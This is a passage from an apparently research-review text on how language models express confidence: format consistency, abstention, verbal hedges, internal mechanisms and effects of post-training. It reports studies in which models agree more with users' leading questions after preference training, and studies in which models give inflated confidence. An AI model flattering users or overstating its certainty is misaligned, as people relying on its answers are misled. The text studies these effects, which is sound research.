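People chose the middle more often than any of the models did. This is nearly the opposite of the Lithuanian survey's result, although both studies used rating scales with few steps. The result also depends on the prompt, since GPT-5 chose 3 about eight times as often with the shorter one. However, the ratings apply to whole reviews, and no one can check whether a review is right the way they can check a factual answer.

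The same study shows that models don't always pull their ratings of other things towards the centre. On a ten-point quality scale, people gave about 10% of the papers an 8. DeepSeek-V3 gave an 8 to 59% of them with the detailed prompt and 93% with the shorter one.

Ratings of 50 are more likely in forecasts of events, because a forecaster who knows nothing about a yes/no question can reasonably say 50. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a public forecasting tournament and compared it with the median human forecast on 23 yes/no questions. GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, not significantly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50, so they tested whether its forecasts were too close to 50. They were typically about 21 points away, compared with 29 for the human median. The difference was not statistically significant,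 but 23 questions are too few to rule out a moderate pull towards the middle, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

### Do models copy people's habits?

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) suggests that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. The models' preference for round numbers fits this idea, but they rarely answer 50. People overuse 50 when they don't know how likely something is, so models that generally copied how people answer surveys should do the same on questions they can't answer. Copying doesn't explain the Lithuanian results well either, because there the models chose the midpoint far more often than the people they were imitating.

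The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the surveys that found too many 50s asked people about events, such as living to 75, whereas most studies of models ask about an answer the model has just chosen. Models do use the lower half of the scale when the question makes a low rating appropriate, as they did for the narrowest margin in Michael and colleagues' test with ages at death.

A fairer test would give models the same questions about events that people answered and count how often the models answer 50. Researchers could then ask the models whether each 50 was an estimate or meant "I don't know", as Bruine de Bruin and Carman did with people.

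## Does stated confidence stay the same when the question format changes?

If a model has a judgement of how likely its answer is to be right, its responses should reflect that judgement in any question format. The ratings need not match exactly, since a label is coarser than a percentage. But questions that get high numbers should also get confident labels, and the model should answer them even when it is allowed to pass. Dai and Wang changed the range of a numeric scale, which tests this only in part because the model still has to produce a number.

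### A number, a label and the option to pass

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three formats in five Qwen2.5 models, an older open family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model got 500 questions from each of six sets: well-known facts, obscure facts, deliberately difficult factual questions, school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics. For every question, the researchers asked for:

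- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a decision to answer or pass, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Before the experiment, the researchers committed to a standard that any two formats should have a rank correlation of at least 0.60. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. All three pairs of formats were far below 0.60.

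| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.13 |
| Number and pass | −0.07 |
| Label and pass | +0.25 |

The negative figure means that the models passed slightly more often where their numbers were higher.

Of the 15,000 numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher. On 26.8% of those questions, about 3,500 in all, the model nevertheless passed. To see why this is inconsistent, take a model that believes its answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score for answering is

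p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and a pass earns nothing, the expected score for answering is above zero whenever the probability of being correct is more than two thirds. At 90%, it is 0.7 points. Caution doesn't easily explain the passes either, because a wrong answer would have to lose 9 points before passing made sense at 90%.

The models' accuracy is a clue to which format is distorted, since the inconsistency alone doesn't show this. On the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their confidence measures, the models answered only 28% correctly. A model with that accuracy would lose an average of 1.16 points per question by answering everything. If accuracy was similar on the other questions, the confidence numbers were far too high and many of the passes were sensible.

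The low correlations are also partly due to ties. Seven eighths of the numbers lie between 90 and 100, so many of them are tied, which limits how strongly they can correlate with another measure. If the numbers were divided only into those below 90 and those of 90 or more, and the models had passed on every question in the lower group, the correlation would still be only about 0.50, given the passes observed in the upper group. Ties can't turn a positive correlation negative, but pooling answers from different models could. A model that gives high numbers and also passes on many questions would lower the pooled correlation even if every model were consistent by itself.

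Larger models may behave differently. Of the five models, the 7-billion-parameter base model was unusual. It had not been trained to follow instructions, and it used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea".

Ghosh and colleagues also measured sampling agreement, using ten answers per question. On the same 842 questions, it had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032), meaning that accuracy varied more across levels of agreement than across levels of stated confidence. It also had a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) because the ratings stayed close to the overall accuracy.

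In this comparison, "stated confidence" means the five labels, not the numbers, and the researchers had recalibrated the labels separately for each model and question set. Recalibration would turn even a constant rating into the model's accuracy on each set, which gives the rating some resolution. Part of the 0.032 may therefore reflect differences in difficulty between the sets, and the labels may be less useful within a single set. Sampling agreement also has a drawback, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

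### When the decision to pass is the unreliable format

The mismatch is reversed in other models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, the same kind of choice with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. For a penalty of λ, answering is the better choice when confidence exceeds λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 67% for a penalty of 2 and 91% for a penalty of 10.

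The models kept answering almost everything as the penalties rose, even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode stated an average confidence of 76%, well below the break-even point, and its decisions to answer or pass were consistent with its stated confidence in only 12% of cases. GPT-5-nano stated 51% on average, and its decisions were consistent in 19%. The Qwen2.5 models made the opposite error, passing when their stated confidence was high enough to justify answering, so no general rule such as "the numbers are too high" covers both groups.

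How often models pass on a question also depends heavily on how the prompt offers the option. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to pass if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, they passed on 20% of the questions. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered the share, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

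Stated confidence hardly predicted whether the models answered or passed. They answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. To test whether uncertainty about their own confidence was the obstacle, Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their response to the threshold scored 0.04 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1. So stated confidence can correlate weakly with passing because the model doesn't apply the scoring rule, however accurate the stated confidence is.

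Kumaran (2026) found much closer agreement between formats in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence as a number or with one of ten labels. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know", with no points at stake. Both kinds of rating predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for labels and 0.20 for numbers.

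*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. Ratings on the ten labels helped predict when the models passed on a question, in all four models tested, even after accounting for token probabilities. Different formats can therefore agree because they reflect something other than the model's knowledge of which answers are right, which Kumaran describes as a readiness to stand behind an answer. A general tendency to be confident on some kinds of question would produce a similar pattern.

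Whether confidence was given as a number or a label still mattered in these larger models. On one question set, Gemma 4 gave the number 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so its numbers could hardly predict anything. Its labels for the same questions did vary with its later decisions.

### Percentages, categories and two-way choices

Changing the format can also change whether a model gives a rating at all. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), Zhang and Coston had six models write code to predict which children reported to welfare services were at risk. Past interventions had affected the outcomes in the data, so a good program had to account for them. They then asked each model how confident it was that its choice of training data avoided this distortion. One version of the question asked for a percentage, and the other offered four categories, from "very confident" to "not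 at all confident". Both allowed "N/A" for code that made no attempt to avoid the distortion.

| Reply to the percentage question | Reply to the category question | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Category | 832 |
| N/A | Category | 331 |
| N/A | N/A | 57 |
| N/A | Category and N/A together | 36 |
| Percentage | N/A | 4 |

The models replied "N/A" to the percentage question for 424 of the 1,260 programs, and to the category question for at most 97. This difference matters because 75% of the programs that failed to handle the problem got an "N/A" on the percentage question, compared with 13% of those that handled it. Even if every "N/A" on the category question went to a program that failed, at most 24% of the failures got one.

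Zhang and Coston warn that the wording also differed, so the scale may not be the cause. The percentage question gave "N/A" its own sentence ("If your approach doesn't attempt…"), while the category question put it last in a list of options. We also can't tell from the counts which category the models chose in the 331 conflicting cases. If they mostly chose "not at all confident", the two replies differ less than they seem to, because a model could reasonably use that category for code that makes no attempt.

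With only two options, a model has no way to give a mild answer. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to answer as survey respondents with given profiles. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the replies to 210 value statements fell on the side of support, compared with 60.7% in yes/no form. When digits replaced the words, support was 65.7% with 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7% with the digits swapped. Averaging these two results cancels any preference for a digit and gives 62%, which is still about 12 points below the result on the 0 to 10 scale.

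The results were less clear in a second task, judging whether news headlines were positive or negative. On a six-point scale, 39.9% of the judgements were positive. The models answered "yes" to "Is this headline positive?" 23.2% of the time and "no" to "Is this headline negative?" 59.3% of the time. The average of the two is 41%, close to the figure from the scale, which suggests that a lean towards "no" caused most of the difference between the yes/no answers and the scale ratings. But when the models answered with the letters K and L, whose meanings the researchers swapped in half the trials, only 24.6% of the judgements were positive. Averaging the two questions and swapping the letters should both remove a preference for particular answer words, but their results differ by 17 percentage points.

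The cut-off for a "yes" may also differ between formats. Lu and colleagues counted any rating above the middle as support or as positive, but a model may say "yes" only at ratings above 6 out of 10. People don't necessarily do the same. The researchers cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents said "yes" more often in a two-way format than on a continuous scale. These findings aren't about a model's confidence in its own answers, but if the pattern carries over, a model that would state 60% might say "no" when asked whether its answer is right.

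### Confidence in words

Phrases such as "very likely" also have to be converted into numbers, which requires deciding what they mean. Models interpret them much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 phrases and compared the results with a synthesis of 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the phrases in the same order. They differed most on "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37, though people also disagree with one another about that phrase.

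Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and, in a separate request, turn the phrase back into a number. The strongest models produced numbers close to the originals. For a few models, the recovered numbers were no closer to the originals than expected by chance.

The results are very different when one measures how models use the phrases in their own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science questions using phrases such as "very likely", then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values predicted which answers were right. The value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and the value for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.92.

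A model could mean 85% by "very likely", as people do, and be right much less often than that, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o takes the phrase to mean 36%. The values also appear to have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The lowest, for "likely", is exactly 0, the highest, for "absolutely certain", is exactly 1, and all the others are multiples of 1/31. Rescaling would produce this pattern if the original values were rounded to two decimals and spanned 0.31. If so, the fitted gap between "very likely" and "absolutely certain" was originally 0.20, not 0.645. The order is still odd, since "very likely" ranks below "I think", but the difference between models and people is probably much smaller than it appears from the published numbers.

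A model can use phrases in its own way and still be informative if each phrase always goes with the same degree of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this in 13 models on 11 sets of questions, with sampling agreement as the measure of confidence. When the absence of any hedge counted as a phrase, the order of the phrases was fairly stable from one set to another, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. These models mainly distinguished between hedging and not hedging, and their choice among hedges conveyed much less. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception, and its correlation stayed at about 0.78.

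Readers also interpret stated confidence imprecisely. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that an AI-written answer conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Japanese readers rated the most confident expressions lower than readers of other languages did.

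Despite this vagueness, verbal hedges sometimes work better than numerical ratings. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used a small model trained on people's ratings to convert hedges to numbers. The table shows their results for GPT-5-mini, which they had told to hedge when uncertain.

| Questions | ECE, words | ECE, number | AUROC, words | AUROC, number |
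|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult facts (SimpleQA) | 0.342 | 0.289 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| General knowledge (NQ-Open) | 0.211 | 0.322 | 0.602 | 0.739 |
| Facts of varying fame (PopQA) | 0.231 | 0.327 | 0.665 | 0.791 |

Confidence stated in words was better calibrated than confidence stated in numbers on two of the three sets, but numbers were at least as good at separating right answers from wrong ones on all three. The open model gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. Terranova and colleagues likewise found that numbers were the worst calibrated of four measures on multiple-choice questions. The better calibration of words needn't mean that the model judged its answers better, because it depends partly on how readers interpret the hedges. If readers took "probably" to mean 60% instead of 75%, an overconfident model would look better calibrated even though its wording was the same.

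### What a stable measurement would have to show

A correlation between two formats is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the ratings are within each format. Researchers could measure this by asking each question twice in the same format, with slightly different wording, and correlating the two sets of ratings. In classical test theory, two noisy measures of the same thing can't be expected to correlate more highly than the square root of the product of these repeat correlations. If the number and the label each have a repeat correlation of 0.5, the highest correlation to expect between them is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.60 would reject even a perfectly stable judgement. If both have repeat correlations of 0.9, a correlation of 0.13 between them means that they measure largely different things. The comparison should use one model and one set of questions that vary enough in difficulty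 to spread the ratings out.

Estimating a model's confidence from its decisions to pass requires varying the penalty for wrong answers. A model that states 80% confidence should answer when a wrong answer loses 3 points (break-even at 75%) and pass when it loses 5 (break-even at 83%). The penalty at which the model switches from answering to passing gives an estimate of its confidence, which can be compared with the confidence it states. This works only for models that apply the break-even rule, which Moon's test with a supplied probability can establish beforehand.

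Agreement between formats would still not be enough to show that they measure a judgement about correctness, because Kumaran found that ratings and decisions are more closely related to each other than to correctness. One way to check is to average each question's ranks across the three formats. If the formats are separate, imperfect measures of one judgement about correctness, some of their errors should cancel, and the average should separate right answers from wrong ones better than any single format does. Averaging should help little if the formats mainly share a response habit.

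Converting between formats can also be less accurate on new kinds of question. When Liu and Cohan estimated the confidence behind each phrase on one part of a question set and applied the estimates to the rest, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. The error rose for all 13 models, to between 0.12 and 0.29, when they applied the estimates to a different question set.

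## What in the model and its training produces these habits?

A language model writes a confidence rating like any other text, one token at a time, and its training determines how probable each token is. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference training, which makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer people or other models preferred.

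Four explanations of the rating habits are in play, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Some numbers are much more common than others in training text | Base models already favour round numbers, whatever the answer |
| Post-training rewards confident answers | Ratings rise during post-training, especially preference training |
| The model has weak access to its own uncertainty | Its internal activity contains information about correctness that doesn't reach the process behind the rating |
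| The model assesses its answer but distorts the assessment when writing the rating | An internal state controls the rating and reflects the answer's quality better than the rating does |

More than one of these can be true. Training text could account for the round numbers, for example, and post-training for the high ones.

### When does a rating form?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model computes its confidence while it answers or only when someone requests a rating. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model, on trivia questions. The model rated its confidence by choosing among labels, and these ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

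The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, the request for a rating and a final colon, after which the model wrote its label. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations at the line break therefore can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. If they still control the rating, the model must have formed something like confidence before it was asked for a rating.

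The researchers first tried steering the model by adding the average difference in activations between high- and low-confidence answers at a single token. Doing this at the line break moved the ratings up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. It also worked at the final colon, but in later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect one token after the line break or just before the answer.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages from other trials, and the ratings fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence. They also swapped line-break activations between trials. When a trial with a confident answer received those from an unconfident one, its rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two confident trials had no comparable effect.

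Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on earlier ones, using a shorter prompt and a scale from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, while blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. This order suggests that the model forms its confidence from the answer, stores it at the line break and reads it out at the colon.

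The path is probably one of several. Even where blocking it had the most effect, about four in five ratings did not change, and with the longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that with the longer prompt the information travels indirectly, through the hundred or more tokens in between. They found that the line break is also important in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small.

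These experiments rule out the simplest version of the common-numbers explanation, in which a model writes a common rating regardless of the answer. They don't show that the stored state is a good assessment of the answer. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer. But the activations explained variation in the ratings, not in correctness, and the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). The extra variation explained by the activations could therefore include a habit, such as higher confidence on certain topics.

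### Confidence as readiness to commit

In Kumaran's later study, ratings predicted whether a model would give its answer to a user better than they predicted whether the answer was right. This suggests that the additional part might be the model's inclination to give the answer, but the finding can also be explained without it. If a model withholds its answer whenever its confidence falls below some cutoff, its confidence will predict very well when it does so, even if that confidence is an honest assessment of whether the answer is right.

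To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the label ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted passing, with a median AUROC of 0.64 over eight combinations of model and question set, but it did not predict correctness (0.49). This argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about how likely its answer is to be right. In these models, they predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. Token probabilities are a poorer guide for four reasoning models, but the ratings of those models also predicted passing better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16.

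Kumaran also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Right after Gemma 4 31B had answered, and before it saw the option to pass, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would pass. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. Some gap is expected because the model makes the decision itself, whereas correctness depends on facts it may not have.

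Along the direction that predicted the decision, the answers fell into two clusters. The smaller one held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which the model later passed. The probe may exaggerate this split because it was trained to separate the answers on which the model passed from the rest. But if the signal is close to all-or-nothing, a model that bases its ratings on it would rarely use the middle of the scale, which would help explain why models so seldom answer 50.

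Steering supports a causal link. When Kumaran pushed Gemma 4 in the direction specific to low ratings, it passed more often.

### What raises confidence in wrong answers?

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push up its ratings of wrong answers in *Wired for Overconfidence*. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and then rated each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In many cases, this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. The researchers used these cases to trace which internal connections pushed up the ratings of wrong answers.

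About 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the preference for high numbers. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The main components were mostly in the middle and late layers and changed little from one question set to another. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one question set were also among the top ten on the other two.

The researchers then replaced Qwen's wrong answers with other answers. For example, Qwen's original answer for Henry Feilden's occupation was "architect", and the correct answer was "politician".

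| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.5 |
| Same meaning, other words | political leader | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to and hardly at all to whether it is correct. Their choice of cases weakens this conclusion, because they kept only wrong answers that the model rated higher than the correct one. If everything the model has learned points to "architect", it should rate "politician", "priest" and "board game" lower, so a real but mistaken judgement of correctness would produce the same table. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the original one.

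Subtracting a fixed correction from the activations of the ten main components, to reduce their effect, lowered ECE on one question set from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The components clearly push ratings up. But the correction was the same for every answer, so the lower ECE doesn't mean that the models had a better assessment of their answers than their original ratings showed. After the correction, Llama's Brier score was 0.161, about what a model with 20% accuracy would get by always giving a rating of 20.

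### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) argues that models contain the information needed for good ratings but fail to express it in their ratings. The study covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. A probe used the activations of Qwen's base model before it answered to estimate how often the model would be right in 50 attempts. The estimates correlated at 0.80 with the actual share of correct answers. Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

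The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing a single pair of directions could miss a connection, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

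This is the strongest evidence for weak access, but it applies to ratings made before the model attempts a problem. The prompt told the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it, so it had no answer to assess. Kumaran and colleagues found the state that controls ratings only after an answer was present. A model could therefore have poor access to its chances before it answers and better access afterwards.

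The same paper's results were less clear when Miao and Ungar compared average activations instead of probes. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, and −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They attribute the reversal to reasoning that interferes with confidence. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written any reasoning or anything else. The wording of the request must therefore have caused the reversal.

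Steering each rating towards the accuracy probe's estimate lowered ECE on mathematical problems from 15–36 points to 3–11. Because the probe had learned from answers of known correctness, this shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model's own ratings draw on it.

The results differ on how early that information appears. In Gemma 4, a probe at the end of the question predicted correctness barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53), while Miao and Ungar's probe performed well when applied before the answer. The types of question may explain the difference. Mathematical problems often look easy or hard, which a probe can detect, but an obscure factual question doesn't necessarily look harder than a well-known one.

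### Before and after preference training

Preference training often relies on a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to score answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether this training rewards high confidence ratings. The researchers attached random ratings to answers and had reward models score them. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one rated 7 to 10 than to the one rated 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad.

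They also compared models before and after preference training. On commonsense questions, the ratings were more spread out before training and clustered near the top afterwards. The calibration results are more mixed. When Llama3-8B answered without step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell on four of six question sets after ordinary preference training, partly because accuracy rose.

Leng and colleagues' results also let us estimate average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table shows this estimate for Llama3-8B.

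| Stage of training | Average confidence on the six sets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 87–99% | 0.52–0.61 |
| Plus ordinary preference training | 89–100% | 0.49–0.65 |
| Plus preference training in which some prompts asked for a rating | 99–100% | 0.50–0.52 |

Ordinary preference training raised average confidence by less than 2 points on every set, because it was already very high. But when the reward model scored answers that included ratings, confidence rose almost to the maximum and became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. So a biased reward model can produce saturation, but most of the inflation in this model was there before preference training began.

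Comparisons of base models with their finished versions show a larger change, though they can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the study of ratings for all four options, also covers the base versions of its six models. The base models had an average ECE of 0.39 for percentages and 0.34 for labels, compared with 0.61 and 0.50 for the finished models in their usual chat format. Without the chat format, the finished models' averages were 0.55 and 0.45, so most of the increase comes from the training itself. But the base models were already far from the ECE of 0 that rating every option at 25% would have given.

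Miao and Ungar found higher average stated confidence in the finished version than in the base version for two of their three models. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 45% to 52% in its base version, depending on the questions, and 88% in its finished version. Qwen2.5-7B went from 60–67% to 88%, while Mistral-7B hardly changed. The base figures are unstable, though. The base Llama's average on one question set is 48.5% in one of their analyses and 18.7% in another.

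Other studies of training stages measure something close to stated confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows a version of Llama-3.1-8B through post-training and counts errors to which the model gave high token probabilities. These errors made up 3.8% of the total after the last stage, nearly 14 times the share in the base model. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, increased the share by 37%, so rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee better confidence.

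*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data with Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, but reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) made calibration worse. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In this study, the worse answers were random wrong labels or empty replies. This suggests that calibration can get worse even when the training data contains no preference for confident wording.

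These studies compare versions of a model from before and after each training stage. The versions come from open models, mostly with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the results are indirect evidence about the newest commercial models.

### Which explanation fits which habit?

The preference for round numbers probably starts with training text. People write round percentages, and models keep choosing multiples of 5 even on scales where those numbers have no special role. But none of these studies measured how often each number occurs in training data or compared the numbers that base and finished models choose.

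The closest attempt is by Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. For each question, they retrieved training texts that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled the request for a rating, then estimated which influenced the rating more. The texts about the question had more influence in 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, an open model, and in 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B, so the larger model may rely more on generic talk about confidence. But the results hardly changed when they left the rating itself out of the calculation, so the method can't explain why a model writes 95 and not 60. It also finds texts by shared words, so it misses related texts that are worded differently.

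Post-training best explains why the numbers are high, and supervised fine-tuning may matter as much as preference training. It is less clear why the numbers lose information. Gemma 4's labels varied with its later decisions even where nearly all its numbers were 100, which fits the explanation that models distort their assessment when they express it as a number. But the finer ratings that Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered from digit probabilities barely improved AUROC. If these models do contain a good assessment, most of it seems to be lost before they choose a number, as the weak-access explanation predicts.

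Post-training seems to explain models' leanings towards "yes" or "no" better than word frequency does, because the leanings change from one release to the next. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm personal choices with no right answer, such as a name for a cat. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. When the models answered with letters instead of "yes" or "no", newer models still agreed less often with the leading question, but much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so part of it was a habit of saying "yes".

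Parikh also tested open models at each stage of training. Telling OLMo 3.1 32B "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 19 points before DPO and by 42 points after. None of the open models resisted "right?" as recent commercial models do, which suggests that the commercial models had additional training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement with users more than doubled after DPO in the smaller OLMo 3 model.

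These are judgements about users' choices and claims. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) tested a model's judgements of its own answers and found that it flagged 68% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. The model was also more accurate after DPO, so its remaining errors may have been harder to spot. None of these before-and-after comparisons also included a question about how likely the model's answer was to be *wrong*, so they can't show whether post-training raises a model's estimate of its own accuracy or only its preference for "yes" and for high numbers.

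## What can be corrected after the ratings are collected?

People who use a finished model usually can't change its training, but they can adjust the ratings it gives. Survey researchers can adjust for response styles in several ways using only the ratings. Confidence researchers can also check which answers were right, and they mostly rely on recalibration, which replaces each rating with the observed accuracy of the answers that received it.

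### Remedies from survey research

The simplest remedy is to ask each question in both directions, flip the answer to the reversed question and average the two. This cancels a constant pull towards one end of the scale, but not extreme or midpoint responding. It assumes that the pull is equally strong in both wordings and that the respondent reads the reversed question as intended. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas doubt the second assumption even for people. Reversed questions are hard to write, and people tend to search their memory for new information when a reversed question appears close to the original. With a model, a researcher can avoid this by asking the two questions in separate conversations, though this doubles the number of requests. The assumption of equal pull is less likely to hold for models. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave probabilities that were too high mainly on negated questions.

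Another remedy is to standardize within each respondent:

standardized rating = (rating − respondent's average) / respondent's standard deviation

Standardizing each respondent's ratings gives everyone the same average and spread, which removes a habit of choosing high numbers or staying within a narrow range. It assumes that respondents' actual confidence doesn't differ in average or spread, but it often does. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models answer the same questions. Model A's ratings average 90 and model B's average 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. A's rating of 80 and B's rating of 60 both become −1, although 80% of A's answers at that rating are right and only 60% of B's are. Standardizing has removed a real difference of 20 points. Standardizing a single model's ratings separately for easy and hard tasks can remove a real difference between the tasks in the same way.

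If two models were both right 80% of the time, a gap between their average ratings would not reflect a difference in accuracy, and removing it would do no harm. The ratings alone don't show whether a gap reflects accuracy. Standardizing one model's ratings on one set of questions (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, but the results are no longer probabilities. If a model always gives a rating of 95, the standard deviation is zero and the standardized ratings are undefined.

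Researchers can also measure the style separately, with questions unrelated to the topic. For extreme responding, they use the share of end-point answers as an index. They then add the index to the analysis as a control variable:

rating = a + b × (the variable of interest) + c × (style index)

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas prefer this family of methods because it can cover several styles at once. They cite a recommendation to use at least five questions per style, or 10 to 14 if the study is about the styles themselves.

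The index has one value per respondent, so it can't correct anything in a study of a single model. A study of many models would have to assume that their habits on unrelated questions carry over to their confidence ratings. That seems doubtful, since all 37 models in the Lithuanian survey used the end points less than people did, while confidence ratings cluster near the top of the scale. The assumption is uncertain for people too. In a comparison that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, acquiescence on unrelated questions hardly correlated with acquiescence on the survey's own questions, but the correlation for extreme responding was moderate to strong.

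Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented cases that respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. A survey on health might describe a man who can walk 200 metres before he has to rest. Researchers then replace each person's self-rating with its position among that person's ratings of the vignettes. The method assumes that all respondents understand the vignettes in the same way, and that each respondent uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves.

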